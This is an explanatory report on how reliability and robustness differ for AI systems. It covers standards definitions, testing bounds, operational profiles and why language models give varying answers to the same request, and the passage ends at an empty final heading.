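# AI reliability and robustness: how they differ, and why models that test well give unreliable outputs

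## What do reliability and robustness mean for an AI system?

A reliable AI system does its job without failing, for as long as its users need it to and under the conditions its makers had in mind. A robust system does its job about as well when those conditions change. A system can have one property without the other, though people often use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech and in much writing on AI.

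*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an airline chatbot that decides refund requests. It receives the same request five times, for the same order and under the same policy, and approves it three times and denies it twice. Nothing changed between the attempts, so the chatbot is unreliable, and unusual conditions don't explain the inconsistency. Suppose the airline fixes this, and the chatbot now decides correctly every time a customer asks "Can I get a refund for my order?" It then denies a refund to a customer with an equally good claim who writes "I want my money back for that booking". The chatbot is still reliable for requests in the first wording, but it isn't robust to rewording.

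### Some terms from machine learning

Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, introduce the basic vocabulary with a spam filter. Developers gather emails correctly labeled "spam" or "not spam". They treat these emails as random draws from a distribution, which describes how often each pairing of email and label occurs. The filter learns its rule from one part of the collection, the training data. The developers keep the rest, the test data, out of training and use it to estimate the filter's accuracy, which is the probability that it correctly labels a new email from the same distribution. If the filter gets 950 of 1,000 test emails right, its accuracy is very probably within 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

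A filter generalises if it does well on emails outside its training data. It has overfitted if it has learned chance features of its training emails, so that its score on them overstates how well it will do on others. Even an estimate of 95% that isn't inflated by overfitting holds only for the distribution that the test emails came from. If spammers change their habits, or the filter is installed in a hospital where half the genuine mail is about medicines, there is a distribution shift. The filter may still do well, but the statistical guarantee no longer applies. The same terms apply to a chatbot, though its accuracy is harder to score because the inputs are requests in free text and several answers may be right.

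A system's errors have two parts. Bias, in the statistician's sense (a different thing from prejudice), is the part that repeats on every run. Variance is the part that differs from one run to the next. Say a courier will in fact arrive in 30 minutes, and one system, asked five times, predicts 38, 40, 40, 40 and 42 minutes. Its average is 40, so its bias is 10 minutes, and its predictions hardly scatter. A second system predicts 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. Its average is exactly right, but a customer who asks once may be told anything. For squared errors the two parts add up:

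average squared error = bias² + variance

That comes to 100 + 1.6 = 101.6 for the first system and 0 + 50 = 50 for the second. Averaging over many runs would reduce the second system's error to nearly 0, but the first system's only to about 100.

### The definitions in standards and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definitions of reliability and robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary that two international standards bodies issued in 2022. Under these definitions, something is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. A system is robust if it can maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances".

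To claim that a system is reliable in this sense, someone must specify how long it will perform, under what conditions, and what counts as performing as required. Nobody can check "The refund chatbot is reliable" until it is made more specific, for example as "The refund chatbot will decide refund requests in English, under this year's fare rules, for a month without a wrong decision." The definition of robustness doesn't include a length of time, and it covers a range of circumstances rather than a fixed set of conditions. It also involves a comparison, since somebody has to measure a system's level of performance beforehand to tell whether the system maintains it. That level doesn't have to be high. A chatbot that gets 40% of refund decisions right however customers phrase their requests has maintained its level of performance, but no airline would say that it performs as required.

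NIST describes reliability as a goal of overall correctness under expected use, over a period that can include the system's entire lifetime. It extends robustness to unanticipated uses and adds that a robust system should minimize potential harm to people in unexpected settings. This last requirement goes beyond the ISO wording. For example, a chatbot that hands every unfamiliar request to a human clerk does what NIST asks, even though it decides fewer cases than before and so performs worse by one measure.

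The NIST text also gives "robustness or generalizability" a single definition. This makes sense if generalising means working in settings beyond the training conditions, which is how NIST uses the word elsewhere in the chapter. Machine learning researchers often use it more narrowly, to mean doing well on new data from the training distribution. A spam filter can do that perfectly and still fail badly when spammers change tactics.

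NIST is revising the framework, and in August 2026 a notice at the top of its *Executive Summary* (2023) still described the new version as in progress. The notice also lists a White House instruction of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These removals don't concern the definitions of reliability and robustness, so the definitions may well survive the revision. The 2023 text remains in use for now.

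Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit among its examples. The April 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires such systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The article does not use the word "reliability", but accuracy and consistency over a system's lifetime cover much of its meaning. However, "consistently" here refers to the level of performance over time. A chatbot that approved three of every five identical requests in both its first and last months would arguably comply, even though chance would decide whether a particular customer's request was approved.

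Robustness in Article 15 mostly means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. Inputs that an attacker designs to cause mistakes fall under cybersecurity instead. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

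These duties do not apply yet because an amending law of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, so there is no official measure yet of an "appropriate level" of robustness.

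### Robustness as a part of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University treat robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability. They study agents, meaning language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. Consistency means behaving the same way when the same task is run again. Robustness means continuing to work when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords an instruction. Predictability is mainly calibration, meaning that the agent should succeed at about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Safety, in their deliberately narrow sense, means that failures do limited damage. Their overall score is the plain average of the first three. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still get a high average score.

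They acknowledge that engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability: the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that nobody can yet apply it to agents. The definition requires a clear notion of failure, but an agent may reach the correct outcome by an unsafe path. It requires knowing which demands the system will face and how often, but an agent on the open web may face nearly anything. It also requires fixed operating conditions, but the software, data and users around an agent keep changing. They therefore call their four dimensions a working way to measure reliability, not a new definition of it, and note that software engineers also counted defects for years before they had a mature theory.

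That is a fair defence of the method, and the study's finding that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy depends on such measures. But the measures are designed to be independent of accuracy. The robustness score, for instance, is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The chatbot that answers 40% of questions correctly however customers phrase them therefore gets a perfect score for robustness to rewording.

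In setting out the classical theory of machine learning, Grote and colleagues equate a model's reliability with its accuracy on data from the distribution it was trained on. Robustness concerns data from outside that distribution. This separates the two terms sharply and allows mathematical guarantees for reliability, but it leaves out performance over time and whether the model responds consistently to repeated requests.

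### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, leave reliability mostly aside and ask what the other word could mean if one made it precise. Their answer is that "robust" is an incomplete predicate, much like "taller". Something (the target) is robust to changes in something else (the modifier), within a certain range of changes (the domain) and up to a certain loss (the tolerance). In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

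d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain D

where d measures how far the target has moved, α is the tolerance, and do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m, as in an experiment. The experiment can be hypothetical. It is enough that the target would stay put if somebody made the change.

Their running example is a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The target is its accuracy in use, and the modifier is the distribution of images it receives. Suppose the model is right on 92% of images from the hospital that trained it, 90% at a second hospital and 85% at a third, where the scanners are older, and that doctors will accept a drop of up to five percentage points. If the domain includes both other hospitals, the model is not robust, because its accuracy drops by seven points at the third. If the domain excludes the third hospital, the same model is robust. Both verdicts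 are correct, so a claim that the model "is robust" is incomplete unless it specifies the domain. Every condition in the domain also counts equally, however rarely it occurs, so the model would still fail to be robust if the third hospital sent only one image a year.

Freiesleben and Grote describe four threats to robustness, with examples from studies from 2018 to 2020. In a natural distribution shift, the model's surroundings change by themselves. For example, a model that had graded eye images for diabetic retinopathy as well as specialists could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but not elsewhere, as when a pneumonia detector relied on hooks at the edges of X-ray images. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately causes the failure,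 as when a coloured patch in the scene disabled a vision system for self-driving cars. In performativity, the model itself causes the shift. In their example, a model that estimates the default risk of loan applicants starts out fair across social groups, but the more privileged applicants learn to game it, and within months marginalised groups are paying higher interest.

Some protections against adversarial attacks may lower a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because they remove features that predicted well. This is one form of the tension NIST sees between accuracy and robustness. The boundaries of the four categories are also not fully settled. Article 15 places adversarial inputs under cybersecurity, and Rabanser and colleagues leave them out of their tests.

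Freiesleben and Grote disagree with NIST's merger of robustness and generalisation. They argue that doing well on new data from the old distribution is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because it only covers cases where the distribution stays the same. If NIST means generalisation to new distributions, they answer, that phrase leaves open which distributions count and how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Their formula specifies both, as the domain and the tolerance. They seem right that generalisation to the old distribution isn't sufficient, but it doesn't follow from their formula that it is necessary. A program that diagnoses COVID-19 by flipping a coin is right half the time at every hospital, so by the formula it is perfectly robust. They deal with such cases by saying that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful once a model generalises well enough. That is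 sensible advice, but it adds a requirement of good performance that isn't in their definition.

### Consistently wrong

Psychologists met a version of this problem long before there was machine learning. They call a test reliable if its scores are repeatable, and valid if it measures what its makers want it to measure. Classical test theory treats a person's observed score X as a true score T plus random error E, and defines reliability as the share of the variation between people that comes from their true scores:

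reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

The term "true score" is misleading, because it means the average score a person would get over endless repetitions of the test, which need not be the truth about that person. For example, an intelligence test might use so many rare words that it mostly measures schooling. People who retake it get nearly the same score, so E is small and reliability is close to 1, but the test is still a poor measure of intelligence. Any error that repeats is counted as part of T. In the terms of the courier example, psychological reliability reflects variance but not bias. A test whose scores are mostly noise can't be valid either, so repeatability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it.

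An AI system can also be consistently wrong, as the refund chatbot would be if it denied an eligible customer on all five attempts. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent outcomes are by taking the share p of runs that succeed on each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. If approval is the right decision, the chatbot that approved three times in five scores 0.04 on that task. A chatbot that approves every time scores 1, as does one that wrongly refuses every time.

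The formula works as intended. An agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random, because its owner can give those tasks to people once someone has identified them. But repeating a task doesn't show whether the agent got it wrong. A customer who asks the same question five times and receives five identical refusals learns nothing about whether the refusal is correct.

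Under the ISO definition, those five refusals are five failures. The rest of this report uses "reliability" in that sense, to mean performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. "Consistency" means repeatability alone, whether the repeated result is right or wrong. "Robustness" means maintaining a level of performance when inputs or conditions change. Wherever possible, the report specifies what the system is robust to and by how much, following Freiesleben and Grote. "Generalisation" keeps its narrower meaning of performing well on data from outside the training set.

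One drawback of this choice is that the ISO sense produces no numbers until someone has specified what counts as a failure, how long the system must work and under which conditions, whereas the Princeton scheme can score today's agents from a handful of repeated runs. Few people have specified these things for an agent that takes on whatever its users type. The EU's wording has the advantage of making performance over a system's whole life a legal duty, which a developer's test before release does not cover. The psychologists' usage is older, so "reliable" in a paper about test scores or repeated model answers may mean only "the same each time". The ISO sense is still better for asking why AI output goes wrong, because it counts a steady mistake as a failure every time it occurs. The psychologists' sense ignores such mistakes, and the Princeton scheme gives an agent that repeats them full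 marks for consistent outcomes, though it lowers the agent's predictability score if it was confident. Accuracy on familiar data, the sense that Grote and colleagues start from, also counts these mistakes, but it leaves out how long the system has to go on working.

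## How does reliability depend on robustness and on use?

A refund chatbot that mishandles group bookings is unreliable for a travel agent who handles little else, but almost faultless for someone who only books single seats. Measuring its reliability therefore requires specifying how often users make each kind of request. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in actual use its operational profile.

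The profile matters because some faults cause failures far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. The number of known faults is therefore a poor guide to reliability. A score on a benchmark of deliberately hard questions is also a poor guide, unless those questions are as common in use as they are in the test.

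### Adding up failures region by region

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turn this into a formula for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They divide the possible inputs into m small regions, or cells, and add up:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the share of use that falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the failure rate within that cell. Robustness affects λᵢ. The inputs in a cell are so alike that they should all get the same answer, so λᵢ is low only if the model keeps giving the right answer as the input varies slightly. A model that gives the same wrong answer throughout a cell is robust there but has a high λᵢ.

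The running example comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps.

1. Divide the inputs. Dong and colleagues estimate from the data how far apart points of different classes always lie, and make the cells slightly smaller than that, so that each cell should contain only one class. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
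2. Estimate use. They place a smooth hill on every data point and add up the hills. The height at the centre of a cell, times the cell's area, is its share of use.
3. Test each cell. They feed the model random points from the cell and count how many it gets wrong. If the cell contains labeled data, that label is the right answer. If the cell is empty, the model's own majority answer stands in for it. A cell that contains both classes counts as failing every time.
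4. Add up. They multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use and sum the results, carrying the uncertainty of both estimates along.

The estimated failure probability is 0.0049, or about 1 in 200. The model's error on ordinary test data is nearly four times as high, at 0.0180. The plain average over all cells, which ignores use, is 0.0030. The weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because the model's mistakes cluster along the boundary between the classes, which runs through the middle of the square, where most of the data lies.

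The gap between 0.0049 and 0.0180 is harder to explain. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the model's robustness, saying that it hardly ever errs within most cells. But they also assume that their data represents actual use. If the test points do too, the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ, and the two figures should agree apart from chance. Two steps in the method may lower its estimate. In an empty cell where the model is wrong throughout, the majority answer is also wrong, so the cell gets a failure rate of zero. The hills are also broad, about a fifth of the square's width, which shifts some weight from the crowded middle to sparser areas where the model does well. Until someone reconciles the two figures, it is safer to plan with the larger one.

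Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) found the reverse order on handwritten digits in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, an earlier version of the same work. The test error was 0.0235, the estimated failure probability was 0.0365 and the unweighted average was 0.1066. The model often failed when the pixels changed slightly, which testing on the original images alone didn't reveal.

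Several of the method's assumptions are doubtful. Developers often balance their training data so that a rare category appears as often as a common one, and a profile estimated from such data is wrong. Records of real use would be better, and they need no human labeling. The method also assumes that the model beats random guessing in every cell. This assumption fails wherever the model is systematically wrong, and those are the most important places for a reliability estimate to identify. The method further assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, which Dong and colleagues call hard to justify, though this mainly affects the margin of error. The method also scales poorly. At 250 slices per dimension, three dimensions already need over 15 million cells, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore compress each picture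 to a handful of numbers and test only a sample of regions.

Making a model more robust doesn't always make it more reliable. Dong and colleagues retrained a traffic-sign detector for a small ground robot to withstand adversarial inputs. Its score on a standard measure of detection accuracy fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness.

For a language model, the counterpart of a cell is one request in all its possible wordings. In Zhao's scheme, the operational profile gives the frequency of refund requests, and a second distribution gives the frequency of each way of phrasing them. If a refund chatbot isn't robust to rewording, its failure rate for such a request is between 0 and 1, depending on how its customers write. The 2021 paper, of which Zhao was the lead author, used "generalisability × robustness" as shorthand for the relation,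 but the formula is a weighted sum, not a product of two scores. Zhao now warns against counting robustness as a separate factor when testers already sample requests in their customers' own words, because the sample then includes the effect of wording.

### When the mix of requests changes

Two invented systems show how reliability and robustness can come apart. Common inputs make up 95% of use and rare ones 5%. System A fails on 0.2% of common inputs and 10% of rare ones. System B fails on 1% of both. Their failure rates per use are:

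A: 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69%

B: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 1% = 1%

A is more reliable. Now suppose that rare inputs rise to 30% of use, perhaps because the airline has started to sell group bookings. A's failure rate becomes 0.70 × 0.2% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.14%, while B's is still 1%. B is now more reliable, although neither model has changed. B was already more robust, in the sense that its failure rate doesn't change with the mix of common and rare inputs. It may still be fragile in other ways, since a change in the mix is only one kind of distribution shift.

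The reliability ranking of the two systems reverses when rare inputs reach about 8.2% of use, which is close to their original share. Choosing between the systems therefore requires a good estimate of the usage profile, and a short usage log won't provide one. If 5 of 100 logged requests are rare, the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. That range includes 8.2%, so the log can't show which system is more reliable. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which covers workflows combining several language-model agents, accounts for this uncertainty by converting the usage log into a range of possible profiles rather than one.

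Real models have shown gaps like A's. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's tasks resembled the first test and 20% resembled the second, the model would succeed on about 84% of them. With the proportions reversed, the success rate would be about 62%. Newer models have higher scores, but the same calculation applies to any model whose performance is uneven.

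### A hundred uses in a row

The definition of reliability includes a length of time, and a failure rate per use doesn't. If each use fails with probability p, and failures are independent of one another, then

chance of n uses without failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 100 uses, small differences in p become large ones:

| | Rare inputs 5% of use | Rare inputs 30% of use |
|---|---|---|
| System A, failure rate per use | 0.69% | 3.14% |
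| System B, failure rate per use | 1% | 1% |
| System A, chance of 100 uses without failure | 50% | 4% |
| System B, chance of 100 uses without failure | 37% | 37% |

A system must be right more than 99% of the time to have an even chance of getting through 100 uses without a failure. For a 95% chance, it can fail only about once in 2,000 uses. The same calculation applies to the steps of a long agent task if one wrong step ruins the task.

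Failures are seldom independent, though. Suppose that all the rare inputs come from one customer in twenty, who sends only rare inputs. A's average failure rate is still 0.69%, but each of the other nineteen customers now has an 82% chance of 100 uses without failure, while the twentieth has practically no chance and can expect ten failures. Across all customers, 78% have no failures in 100 uses, compared with 50% if failures were independent. Clustering leaves more customers without failures and concentrates the failures among the others. An average failure rate doesn't show this, which is one reason Zhao insists that a reliability claim specify whose use it covers.

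Correlation also makes backup systems less effective. Suppose two teams separately build systems with A's failure rates, and the airline makes a mistake only if both systems fail on the same request. If their failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0069², or about once in 21,000 requests. But rare inputs are hard for both systems. Even if their failures are independent within each group of inputs, the probability is 0.95 × 0.002² + 0.05 × 0.1², or about once in 2,000. Experiments with separately written programs had found some gain in reliability, but much less than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give two reasons: some inputs are harder for every program, and different programmers make similar mistakes. Two language models trained on much the same text could well have both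 problems.

### How much testing is enough?

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a system with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 tests without a single failure. A system that only just meets the target will usually fail at least one of them. Even a system that fails half as often, once in 2,000 tests on average, has only a 22% chance of passing all 3,000.

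The inputs also have to come from actual use, in the right proportions. Three thousand runs of one prompt bound the failure rate for that prompt only. This limits methods such as the one in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which treats repeated runs as independent trials and extrapolates to sustained use. The tests have to be independent too. If testers collect their 3,000 requests from only 30 customers of the two kinds above, there is about a one-in-five chance that none of the 30 sends rare inputs, in which case A's failure rate would appear to be 0.2%.

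Testers can test rare inputs more often than they occur in use, provided that they weight the results to match the operational profile. This gives them a separate failure rate for each kind of input. If the mix of inputs changes, they can then recalculate the overall failure rate without running a new test, which they couldn't do from a single overall score.

No feasible amount of testing can show that a system meets a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system that may fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the frequent faults show up first and the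 remaining ones are increasingly rare. As programmers removed six bugs from one experimental program, its failure rate per input fell from 98% to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

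t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand, so showing that it has an even chance of running for a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Engineers know how a system was built, how earlier versions performed and what its safeguards are, and Bayesian methods can combine this knowledge with test results. In the simplest model, prior evidence counts as a number of tests already passed. If a team can justify counting its experience with an earlier version as 2,000 clean tests, it needs only 1,000 more to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini accept the method but expect little from it. For example, if a way of building software has succeeded on all five of its previous projects, an observer with no other information should give it a 6 in 7 chance of succeeding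 on the next, which is far below the confidence that an aircraft requires.

The strength of the reply depends on the target failure rate. At 1 in 1,000, tests and prior evidence can each contribute substantially. At 1 in a billion, the 3/n rule requires three billion tests without a failure, so a team that has run 3,000 has a millionth of the evidence it needs and must get the rest from its prior belief.

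Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that expert judgment will remain part of reliability assessments and deserves formal treatment. For example, an expert might be 99% sure, before testing, that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the other 1% is assigned to the worst case, a system that fails every time, the expert's overall probability that the next use fails is about 1 in 100. A few tests without a failure would rule out a system that bad, but not one that fails once in several hundred uses.

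Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by their argument two decades later but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation is faithful and whether each output is judged correctly. The second doubt is especially serious for language models, because running 3,000 requests costs little but a person or another model has to judge every answer. If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 answers with no reported failures support an upper bound of 2 failures per 1,000 requests, instead of the 1 per 1,000 that a perfect judge would support.

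*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes the next n tasks without failure under a given operational profile. The method groups tasks into domains such as coding, with subdomains such as Python and C++, and uses results from one subdomain to help estimate reliability in neighboring ones. It then weights the results by how much each domain is used. It starts from a range of prior beliefs instead of a single one, and so reports a range of estimates. If the team in the earlier example can't say whether its past experience is worth 2,000 clean tests or none, then after 1,000 new clean tests its upper bound on the failure rate lies between 0.1% and 0.3%.

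Their model treats tasks as independent, which they consider reasonable when each one starts in a fresh chat. They say this assumption does not hold for agents or long conversations, where earlier results affect later ones. They also leave open what counts as a failure, because language models, unlike aircraft software, have no specification.

Zhao gives an example of what a usable claim might be for a chatbot that answers billing questions. The company accepts a version only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures, such as materially wrong billing advice, is below 2.5% per conversation. The threshold is hypothetical, and the full assessment procedure has not yet been validated. By the 3/n rule, about 120 conversations without a serious failure would meet the threshold, provided that they come from different customers and in the proportions in which real disputes arise. A few reviewers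 could check that many conversations in an afternoon. The result would apply only to the version tested, and only while customers keep bringing the same mix of disputes.

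## Why does the same model answer the same request differently?

A chatbot that fails 1% of the time may fail every time on one request in a hundred, or one time in a hundred on every request. The second pattern can arise because language models generate text partly at random, and because the computers that run them add some variation.

### Drawing one word at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes four steps:

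1. The model processes the request and everything it has written so far, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It draws one token at random, so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten.
4. It adds the token to the text and returns to step 1.

A setting called temperature controls the second step. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the probability of token i at temperature T:

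P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

Here zᵢ is the token's logit, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature magnifies the differences between logits, and a high one shrinks them. Suppose a refund chatbot has written "Your refund is" and only three tokens could come next. With invented logits, the probabilities are:

| Next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
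| approved | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| denied | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| pending | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit, in this case "approved".

Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early draw can decide the whole reply. After "denied", for example, the model will probably go on to give reasons for a denial. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, only about one in 23,000 replies of 1,000 tokens would use the most likely token every time. Most departures from it, though, are harmless changes of wording.

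### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the variation

Without the random draw, the same request should always produce the same reply, but it often doesn't, partly because of rounding. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true sum is zero.

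Something must also change the order of the additions between one request and the next. The calculations that produce a language model's logits don't normally add numbers in the order they arrive. This contradicts a common explanation, that graphics chips do many calculations at once and add up the results as they finish. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip, the results were identical every time.

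The order of the additions changes because a server processes different customers' requests together in batches, which grow and shrink with traffic. When a batch is small, the software may split a long sum among several of the chip's cores to keep them all busy. When it is large, each core can do whole sums by itself. Splitting a sum changes the order of its additions and therefore the rounding. The batch size thus affects the result, and customers can neither see nor control it, but no information leaks from one customer's request into another's reply.

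Thinking Machines tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The two continuations presumably had nearly equal logits, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one the model chose, and the texts diverged from there. Both birthplaces are correct, but the difference would matter more if the near-tie were between "approved" and "denied".

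The fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. This required changes to three kinds of operation. In one, attention, the usual software splits a long sum into equal pieces, one for each core it will use, so a sum of 1,000 items might become four pieces of 250. The modified software always cuts pieces of 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these changes, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

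The fix slows the model down because it leaves some cores idle. On a much smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version, still about 60% longer than with the ordinary software. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimisation, so these figures are better evidence that the fix is feasible than of how much it will eventually slow models down.

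The fix also requires the hardware and software to stay the same, since a different chip or software version may round differently. Commercial services are likely to send successive requests to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the probabilities it returned for the next token kept fluctuating around their averages. A lasting shift in those averages would instead suggest a change in the service itself.

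### Counting successes over several runs

To measure how much these variations matter, testers run each task several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, which Rabanser and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Yao and others, is the probability that all k succeed. If a task has success rate p and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

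and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. Outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, measures how far each task is from a coin flip. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, and (2p − 1)² is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum.

Two hypothetical agents take a test of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 70 and never solves the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task.

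| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| pass^5 | 70% | 17% |
| pass@5 | 70% | 99.8% |
| Outcome consistency, many runs | 1 | 0.16 |
| Outcome consistency, expected from five runs | 1 | 0.33 |

B is better for someone who can recognise a correct answer, because five attempts will almost always include one, but A is better for unattended work once the user knows which 30 tasks it fails.

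B's last two scores differ because a handful of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. Five coin flips can't split evenly, so even an agent with p = 0.5 on every task, whose true consistency is 0, can expect to score 0.2. In general, if the true consistency is C, the expected score from K runs is

C + (1 − C)/K

For B, that is 0.16 + 0.84/5 = 0.328. Testers can correct for this by multiplying the measured score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1, which for B gives (5 × 0.328 − 1)/4 = 0.16. The correction matters when comparing a test of five runs with a test of 20.

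An agent that always fails also scores 1 on outcome consistency, so testers need to report the success rate too. Outcome consistency also doesn't show how an agent reached its results. Two successful runs may take different actions and cost different amounts, which makes agents harder to audit and budget for. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compare how often each kind of action occurs in each pair of runs and in what order, and measure how much time and money vary between runs. They identify consistency as one of the two areas where agents most need work.

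### Running again and rewording

Customers more often ask for the same thing in different words than send an identical message repeatedly. Changing the wording of a request tests a model's robustness, whereas repeating the same wording tests its consistency.

Suppose half of a chatbot's customers ask for a "refund", and it always handles their requests correctly. The other half ask for their "money back", and it gets 40% of those right. Its overall success rate is 70%, so the variance of a single result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This splits into two parts:

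0.21 = 0.12 + 0.09

The 0.12 is the variation between runs of the same wording, averaged over the two wordings (0 for "refund" and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for "money back"). The 0.09 comes from the difference between the wordings and would remain even if the chatbot's answer to each wording never varied. A tester who reruns only the "refund" wording sees no variation and might conclude that the chatbot is perfect.

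### Requests spread over a conversation

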